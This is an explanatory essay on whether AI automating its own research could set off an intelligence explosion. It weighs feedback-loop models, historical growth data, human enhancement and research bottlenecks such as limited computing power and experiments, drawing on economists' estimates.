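The equation L = C × A assumes that AI does all the research. At present, people and AI systems share the work, so better software adds less to research effort than the equation implies. Cunningham and colleagues developed a more general condition that covers partial automation.

The basic measure is elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements through two loops. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps in finding it. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total feedback.

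For example, suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The improvement in algorithms then speeds up discovery by 0.4% (0.8 × 0.5) through capability. If it also directly slows discovery by 0.2%, because the remaining ideas are harder, the net effect is a 0.2% speedup.

Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if the total is above 1. The growth rate then rises even if the number of people, computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed. The simple model is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through the AI workforce is λ. The total is then 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

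Even if AI did all AI research, progress could slow because ideas became harder to find too quickly. Progress could also accelerate while people still did some of the work. On this account, whether an intelligence explosion follows once a machine can design better machines also depends on the strength of the feedback, though Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

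Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score, to estimate how strong the loop would have to be. They assumed that research effort at AI companies and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been tripling every year, which implies a return to research of about 1. By their figures, tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. Those seven points would then have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

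Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Switching to the newer model would therefore have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, its AI programming tool. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

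The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's own impressions. The survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. And even if engineers do get four times as much work done, research speeds up by less than fourfold, because it also needs computing power and other inputs. These problems suggest the loop is weaker than 9% per point implies.

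The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of algorithmic progress cited in the same paper range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would be high enough for acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves out this growth because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input.

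The authors concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but was probably strengthening. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more to research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models could barely help with research. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may already add more per point.

There is also evidence that AI runs out of improvements quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to human labour diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve came from a single run, so it is only a hint that a feedback loop could look strong at first and then weaken.

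Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Suppose training an AI requires two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that step free would halve the total cost, but further progress would then depend entirely on the other step. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

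### More capable AI and cheaper AI

The Jones model treats AI researchers as a simple number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

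Research accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for its own tasks, but progress is eventually limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. Teaching them the last few jobs that only people could do makes them more useful, but there are still only 1,000 of them, and a workforce of fixed size can't keep up the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

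In this model, capability and efficiency each have their own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, as listed in the table of estimates. Tadepalli estimated the return for capability from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

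Given the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. If people initially had to do half of the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. About half of this progress came from greater computing power, which stays fixed in a software loop. Excluding that half, the return for capability is still 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

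Efficiency is therefore more likely to hold the loop back. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. The ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence so, as Tadepalli stresses, the 49% is not a probability of acceleration.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Estimates from Tadepalli's four sources range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Better data on the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance would reduce that uncertainty more than another measurement of what the best models can do.

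The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which probably makes acceleration look easier than it is. It also treats superhuman research judgement only as a gain in efficiency. That could make acceleration look harder than it is, if such judgement led researchers to discoveries they would otherwise miss.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that the feedback is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each improvement in AI adds to research now, while Tadepalli asked what would happen in the long run if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent pace. The feedback could become strong enough once AI, rather than people, does most of the work.

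### Software, chip designs and chip factories

So far, the amount of computing power has been fixed. AI could also help to increase it, by designing better chips or by building more of them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops and give rough odds that each would accelerate by itself once AI had taken over the work:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room for growth before physical limits |
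|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Many months to produce a stock of new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The slower feedback loops, chip technology and chip production, are more likely to accelerate. In chip technology, each doubling of research effort has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output at least keeps pace with input unless raw materials become scarce. Any improvement in the robots would then make the loop accelerate.

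The software loop would probably start first because it needs no factories or physical experiments. If it proved too weak alone, the other loops could add enough feedback. Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. These odds are rough judgements that don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

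Money can create another loop, since better AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, loops that are individually too weak can together produce an acceleration. If the software loop contributed 0.6 and the loops through revenue contributed 0.5, the total would be 1.1. But people can't build factories or raise money as quickly as they can change software, so feedback that includes these steps is slower.

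An intelligence explosion could therefore happen in stages. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software efficiency quickly rises about a thousandfold, and then progress slows. Later, the chip loops start slowly and eventually become extremely fast. Someone who looked only at the years in between might conclude that the feedback had failed.

### Would other innovation speed up too?

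Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up innovation in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for AI to keep improving its own algorithms.

Suppose that algorithms improve as in the example with r at 2, so that each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and that the first doubling makes AI 10% more useful outside AI research, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Progress in algorithms accelerates, but the growth rate of AI's usefulness elsewhere falls from about 10% a year during the first doubling to 7% during the second and 5% during the third. As in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

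AI that learned to improve algorithms could make research smarter still, even if it learned little about biology or construction, perhaps because those fields offered too little data. Progress would be fastest where AI can check its own results quickly, as in programming, games and parts of mathematics. It can test whether a program is faster by running it, but finding out whether a drug works can take years.

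Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they say narrow progress could spread. For example, an AI system that was only trying to do better on tests might discover how to learn a new subject from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

Rapid growth in AI test scores is therefore weak evidence about innovation as a whole. Faster progress in fields that the AI companies were not trying to improve would be more direct evidence.

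### Could smarter people create the same loop?

People with better minds might find better ways to improve minds, and the same condition would apply. With A as the state of enhancement technology, growth accelerates only if each advance improves enhancement researchers' abilities enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next advance.

Existing enhancements look too weak for smarter research to keep making research smarter. Schooling and drugs produce modest gains at best. The gains would also need to compound, and Charles Jones doubts that people learn faster from one generation to the next.

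The human loop would also be slow. If each generation of people selected as embryos took 25 years to start research and was 20% more productive than the last, productivity would rise by only about 0.7% a year. Successive gains of 20%, 30% and 45% would be an acceleration, but they would take 75 years, and other changes in research would probably matter far more over that time.

Better tools take effect much faster than better genes, because a researcher can start using a new program the day it appears and help write the next version. The estimate of 9% per point applies to this kind of loop, since it comes from people working with AI, not from AI working alone.

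## Did more and better minds speed up innovation in the past?

Advances in technology may have led to further advances long before computers, because better farming fed more people and more people had more ideas. Estimates suggest that world population growth sped up over most of history, as we would expect if this were true, although the oldest figures are little more than guesses. There is less evidence that better minds, rather than more of them, sped up innovation.

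### More people, more ideas, more food

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the loop from two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them. The second is that, until recently, population always rose to the maximum that existing technology could feed. Together they give:

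growth rate of technology = a constant × population

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ land's share of output

If land's share of output (the part that goes to landowners) is one-third, 1% better technology feeds about 3% more people. Technology's growth rate is proportional to population, and population's growth rate is proportional to technology's, so doubling the population should double its percentage growth rate.

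Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each extra billion people went with yearly population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The table compares the growth that his main estimate implies with the growth in his data:

| Period beginning | Population | Growth implied by the estimate | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.00% | 0.03% |
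| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The fit between AD 1 and 1960 is good for such a simple model. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth, but that figure depends heavily on the last two centuries, because growth was too small to vary much before then. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%.

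Kremer also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger regions, which had started with more people, had more advanced technology. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the four regions still inhabited would have had a one in 24 chance of ranking in this order. But the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. And when Kremer set his model to match the Old World, it predicted only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the estimated density.

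Kremer's simple model leaves out the fishing-out effect, and adding it changes what the history implies. With land's share at one-third, doubling the level of technology makes it possible to feed eight times as many people, who have eight times as many ideas if λ is 1. But if β is 3, roughly Jones's estimate for the modern US, the doubling also cuts each person's contribution to the growth rate to one-eighth. The two effects cancel, so the growth rate stays constant. For growth to have accelerated, either β or land's share must have been lower. Kremer combined the historical pattern with modern growth rates and estimated β at 0.6 and λ at 1.2.

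Past acceleration is weak evidence that the return to research, r, is above 1. With land's share at one-third, each doubling of technology multiplies the number of possible inventors by eight, so the human loop accelerates whenever r is above one-third. In the AI software loop, each doubling of efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 1.

### How good are the ancient figures?

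In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He also found that the model may no longer predict acceleration if one of its key parameters comes from more recent data.

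Small errors in early population estimates can change whether growth appears to have accelerated. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.061% a year from then to 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 1.5 times his estimate, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slowed. One commenter on Garfinkel's post agreed that we can learn little from these centuries, but argued that growth has also accelerated since 1500, a period with better data.

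Estimates of ancient economic output provide little evidence independent of population estimates. According to Hanson (2000), the economist Brad De Long filled a gap in the record by inferring income per person from population growth, using a relationship that held between about 1850 and 1950. An error in the population figures therefore carries over into the output estimates.

The economist Robin Hanson saw the same history as a series of jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divided the last two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry. Growth was roughly steady within each era, and about a hundred times faster than in the era before. If that is right, growth did not gradually speed up during the farming era as the number of farmers rose, although Kremer's model predicts that it should have. Hanson suggested that after another jump, the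 economy could double within days. But he was extrapolating from only two past jumps, and the pattern does not explain what would cause a third.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is the most careful statistical work on the smooth version. It allows for random shocks, such as epidemics, that feed into later growth. In Roodman's preferred estimate, each doubling of world output since 10,000 BC raised the growth rate by about 46%. If this pattern is projected forward, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman does not take this literally, but he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of the last two centuries suggests, and that it could collapse as well as take off.

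Roodman's model also predicts the Industrial Revolution poorly. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, he reported that a version fitted to data up to 1700 gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level by that year. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and that these episodes may all be over.

### The broken link

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%. Kremer's estimate would imply growth of about 4% with the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. The essay *1960* describes the same break in economic growth. For most of history, the world economy had been doubling in less and less time, on a trend that would have brought the doubling time to zero around the early twenty-first century.

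In 1960, three researchers made the best-known forecast of this kind when they calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argue that such a date is still informative because the trend must break by then, though the date doesn't show what will break it. They also found faster-than-exponential improvement in six long data series on information technology, and those trends must eventually break too.

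The population trend broke because fertility fell, as the fuller version of Kremer's model predicts. In that model, as population grows, technology eventually improves too fast for population to keep up, so incomes rise. Above some level of income, parents have fewer children. More output then no longer leads to more people, which breaks the loop's link from output to inventors. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why world growth accelerated for 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the last 150. The link weakened earlier in some places than in others. By Roodman's figures, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

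AI could restore the link, because companies can spend extra output on computers and run more AI researchers on them. A LessWrong review of *1960* argues that population growth is no longer the main constraint if AI systems can copy themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. The AI growth started from almost nothing and includes improvements in ability as well as numbers, so it can't continue for long without changing what "labour" means. Even if AI restored the link, innovation might not speed up, because ideas would still get harder to find.

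### Rising test scores, falling research productivity

Average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled results from 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 IQ points a decade. Over the same period, US research productivity fell 41-fold. If rising test scores meant smarter researchers, and smarter researchers were enough to make ideas easier to find, research productivity should have risen.

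But it isn't clear that people became much more intelligent in general. Pietschnig and Voracek found gains of 4.1 points a decade on tests of abstract reasoning, but only 2.1 on tests of acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. In *Is the Flynn Effect on g?*, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013) reported that scores had, if anything, risen less on the tests that best measure general ability. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the kind of puzzle in the tests.

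If everyone's general ability had risen by three points a decade between 1930 and 1980, or 15 points in total, the share of people above the 1930 level for an IQ of 145 would have grown 17-fold, from about 0.13% to 2.3%. It is also hard to believe that the number of people with the ability of a leading physicist grew that much. The gains may have been smaller at the top, where people already had good schooling and nutrition.

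Even if the gains were real, they could have helped without stopping the decline in research productivity. Suppose they doubled what each researcher could do over seventy years, an improvement of 1% a year. Research productivity still fell by about 5% a year. Without the improvement it would have fallen by about 6% a year, and the total fall would have been 82-fold. This history is evidence against expecting a modest rise in average intelligence to reverse the trend, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a large rise in the ability of the people or machines that do the research.

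### Mathematical talent

The evidence is clearer for individuals. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. They compared the contestants' scores, out of 42, with their later research. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, ten extra points would mean about 29% more publications and 55% more citations, even though everyone in the sample was already among the best young mathematicians in their country. Gold medallists were also about fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

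An olympiad score measures training and determination as well as ability, and a medal may help a contestant get into a good university. Circumstances also matter, since contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. The study can't show how much faster mathematics would advance with more high scorers, because somebody else might have proved many of the same theorems a few years later. It is still good evidence that differences in ability matter among the most able people, which a model that only counts researchers would miss.

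### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection is the most direct way to raise the ability of future researchers. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated the average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence:

| Selection | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points |
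| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points |

The returns diminish quickly, since choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain. The figures also assume much better genetic prediction than exists. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that selection using the genetic scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points.

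If parents used selection for one child in ten, a gain of 11.5 IQ points would nearly double the number of people above 145, while a gain of 2.5 points would raise it by only about 7%. World research effort grows by almost 7% in two years. Either gain would also take a generation to have an effect.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection, in which laboratories would turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm and breed several generations in a dish. They thought ten generations might add up to 130 IQ points. Biologists have made eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but had not done so for human reproduction by 2025.

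Ordinary embryo selection is already commercially available. In 2025, the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offered parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. The customers are few and their children very young, so nobody can yet check whether the predictions are accurate, let alone whether selection leads to better research.

### Does each success make the next one harder?

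Plebe and Perconti (2011), in *The slowdown hypothesis*, doubted that smarter machines would lead to ever faster progress. They accepted that people could build intelligent machines, but thought that each major success in simulating the mind had slowed the field down by revealing how much work remained. In vision, for example, neuroscientists discovered in 1959 how cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to what the eye sees, and researchers later simulated those cells successfully. Artificial vision seemed close, but the rest of the visual system turned out to be far more complicated. They also cited a 1990 neural network by Jeffrey Elman that picked up some grammar from a tiny vocabulary, and wrote that no model in the following twenty years had matched its results.

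They added that intelligence is partly social. People predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, which Plebe and Perconti thought required consciousness, and consciousness seemed increasingly hard to explain. A commenter on their abstract objected that this adds no difficulty, because if intelligence requires consciousness, anyone who builds intelligence will also have built consciousness, and if it doesn't, engineers can ignore consciousness.

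Yudkowsky replied when the chapter appeared in 2012. He argued that if returns to intelligence diminished sharply, evolution should have needed far longer to get from early hominids to humans than from the first brains to early hominids, but it needed far less time. He also thought that technology had produced growing results from roughly constant effort. An intelligence explosion would fizzle only if these returns fell sharply just past the human level, and he saw no reason why they should.

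Plebe and Perconti's claims about vision and language proved wrong within a few years. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate in a major image-recognition contest from about 26% to 15%. The best language models were barely coherent in 2019, but by early 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they were outscoring PhD-level experts on difficult science questions. The length of tasks that AI can complete has also kept doubling. Plebe and Perconti may have been right that the brain keeps turning out to be more complicated, but that did not hold back AI, because the networks learned from data and their designers didn't need to understand the rest of the visual cortex first.

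This progress doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's account either, because the effort behind it wasn't constant. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If we count better algorithms too, training GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective computing power as training GPT-2. Effort has also grown in technology more generally. The number of possible inventors rose enormously over the period that Kremer studied, and American research effort has risen steeply since the 1930s even as growth slowed.

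Evolution is a better example of steady effort with growing results, but even there the results came slowly. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that technology barely advanced for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Larger brains may have been necessary for the advances that followed, but innovation also needed many more people and a long accumulation of knowledge before it sped up. The example also involves a selection effect, since only a species whose intelligence had produced results could ask the question.

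Yudkowsky makes a stronger argument in his later work. People have used their discoveries to improve farming, science and computers, but never to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to make itself more intelligent, so its progress might be much faster than anything in human history. If so, the historical record can neither rule out an intelligence explosion nor show that the returns to self-improvement would be high enough to cause one.

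## What limits research when thinking becomes cheap?

An AI that kept making itself more intelligent would still have to test its ideas. Discovery takes experiments, instruments, materials and time as well as thought. In 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no mind, however clever, could figure out how the human body works just by reading the existing scientific literature.

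Even writers who expect a rapid acceleration accept that experiments take time, but they disagree with Kelly about how much this would slow research. The size of the delay depends on whether better thinking can reduce the need for experiments and whether machines can also run them.

### The 80% example

Suppose a project takes ten years, with eight years of thinking and two of experiments. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the project takes two years, so it runs five times as fast. No further gain in intelligence can make it faster. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law:

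speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of time spent thinking and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up 80% of a project's time, making it ten times faster already brings most of the benefit that faster thinking can offer. After that, more equipment, such as a second microscope, may help more than greater intelligence.

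The limit applies only if researchers still need the same experiments. If better thinking also let them skip half the experiments, the project would take one year, ten times as fast.

### When the scarcest input decides

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2.

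A standard formula for research that depends equally on thought, T, and experiments, E, is:

research = [½ × T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of T × E. The table starts with T and E both at 1, then increases thought while experiments stay the same:

| σ | Research with 10 times the thought | 100 times | Unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|---|
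| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative. The term for thought then shrinks towards zero as thought increases, and the supply of experiments alone limits how much research can achieve. If σ is 0.5, the results match those for a project that spends half its time thinking. If σ is zero, extra thought achieves nothing. For example, an observatory whose telescope is busy every night gets no more observations by hiring quicker astronomers.

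### Weak links in the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this logic to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They divided production and research into tasks that machines gradually take over. Growth could explode if AI took over every task in both. Otherwise, in Bazzichi and colleagues' summary, the parts of the economy that are hard to improve hold growth back.

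Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When one part of the economy becomes far more productive, its products get so much cheaper that it accounts for a shrinking share of spending, and overall growth depends more on the parts that lag behind. Farming, for example, now produces less than 1% of US output. If AI made hypotheses almost effortless to produce, progress would similarly come to depend on laboratories.

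Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the lagging tasks as weak links. They calculated what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed:

output would multiply by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that now goes to those tasks. With s at 80% and σ at 0.5, output rises fivefold, just as in the 80% example. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Infinitely productive software would then raise US output by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. If AI did everything a remote worker can do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%. The result depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.75, the same automation would more than triple output.

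The calculation also leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Suppose a laboratory has eight people who design experiments and two who run them. If AI takes over the design work and the eight leave, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before. If those eight learn to run experiments instead, it can run five times as many, provided it also gets more equipment.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated growth as machines gradually take over the production of goods and ideas. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole, and in the other, as fast as they have in the computer industry.

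| Machines improve as in | Growth at the start | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 2.0% a year | 2.5% by 2075 |
| The computer industry | 4.2% a year | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

In the private business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually be able to do every task. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. An acceleration could therefore end with slower growth than today's, and we couldn't tell in advance from present data.

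In the computer industry version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this version starts with growth at about twice its historical rate, and the US figures for 2025 and 2026 show no such jump.

The private business version has a different weakness. Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast automation had spread by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic". By their estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If automation had spread half as fast as they estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

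In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that machines would have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerated. Jones notes in the journal version that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

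### Why growth could still explode

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a more favourable result. In their model, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

This may seem to contradict the idea that the scarcest input sets the limit, but the limit itself can move. Tadepalli's model of AI research, which has a similar structure, shows how. If only people can do a share h of research tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour:

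maximum research = number of human researchers × (1 ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, halving h quadruples the maximum, because the same people can concentrate on half as many tasks and there are half as many weak links. As h falls from 100% to 50%, 25% and then 12.5%, the maximum rises to 4, 16 and then 64 times its starting level. People remain necessary, but research can keep accelerating if h falls fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas and AI labour becomes abundant enough to approach the higher maximum.

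All of these models allow for bottlenecks, and their conclusions differ mainly because of how fast the tasks that need people disappear. Aghion, Jones and Jones take the pace of automation as given. Jones and Tonetti let new ideas speed it up, but match its past pace to US history since 1950. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ask how fast automation would have to be for growth to explode. Someone who expects AI to spread through research much faster than earlier machines spread through the economy could accept Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but reject their forecast of slow change.

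Faster automation would also not remove delays that are part of what researchers want to observe, such as the two days cells might take to divide or the five years patients might take to relapse. These models leave out such delays because they treat a bottleneck as a task that someone performs, which a better machine can always speed up.

### Is computing power a bottleneck in AI research?

In AI research, most experiments are training runs, which need computing power. If thought can't replace those runs, an intelligence explosion based on software alone would stall once there were more AI researchers than experiments the available computers could run.

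Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the computing power each company used per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages. As computing power became much cheaper, the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that AI companies can easily replace computing power with thought.

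In the second version of their analysis, they assumed that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, and got the opposite result. If computing power gets ten times cheaper but a useful experiment needs a thousand times as much of it, each experiment costs a hundred times more. Measured this way, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies had spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thought can't replace experiments at all.

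If σ is above 1, a software explosion depends on whether the return to research, r, is high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion could happen only if better algorithms made further improvements easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't settle the question. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive, cite another estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two estimates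 may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but if the ratio changed over the years, either result could be badly wrong.

How much limited computing power slows research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. AI that was better than people at choosing and interpreting small tests would therefore ease this limit without any new chips.

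Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt that careful thought could replace most experiments. While building the Tülu 3 model, its developers found that a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, which the article describes as a lucky find. The article also argues that companies short of computing power are unlikely to let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. That constraint may ease as the supply of AI chips grows, but progress would then depend on hardware as well as software.

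### The case for a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that physical limits would probably not prevent a century of technological progress in ten years. They measure a century of progress by recent growth in total factor productivity, about 1.25% a year, which would raise productivity roughly 3.5-fold in a hundred years. They calculate that achieving this in a decade would require about a 600-fold increase in total research effort if thinking were the only input. They conservatively forecast a ten-million-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human research ability, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

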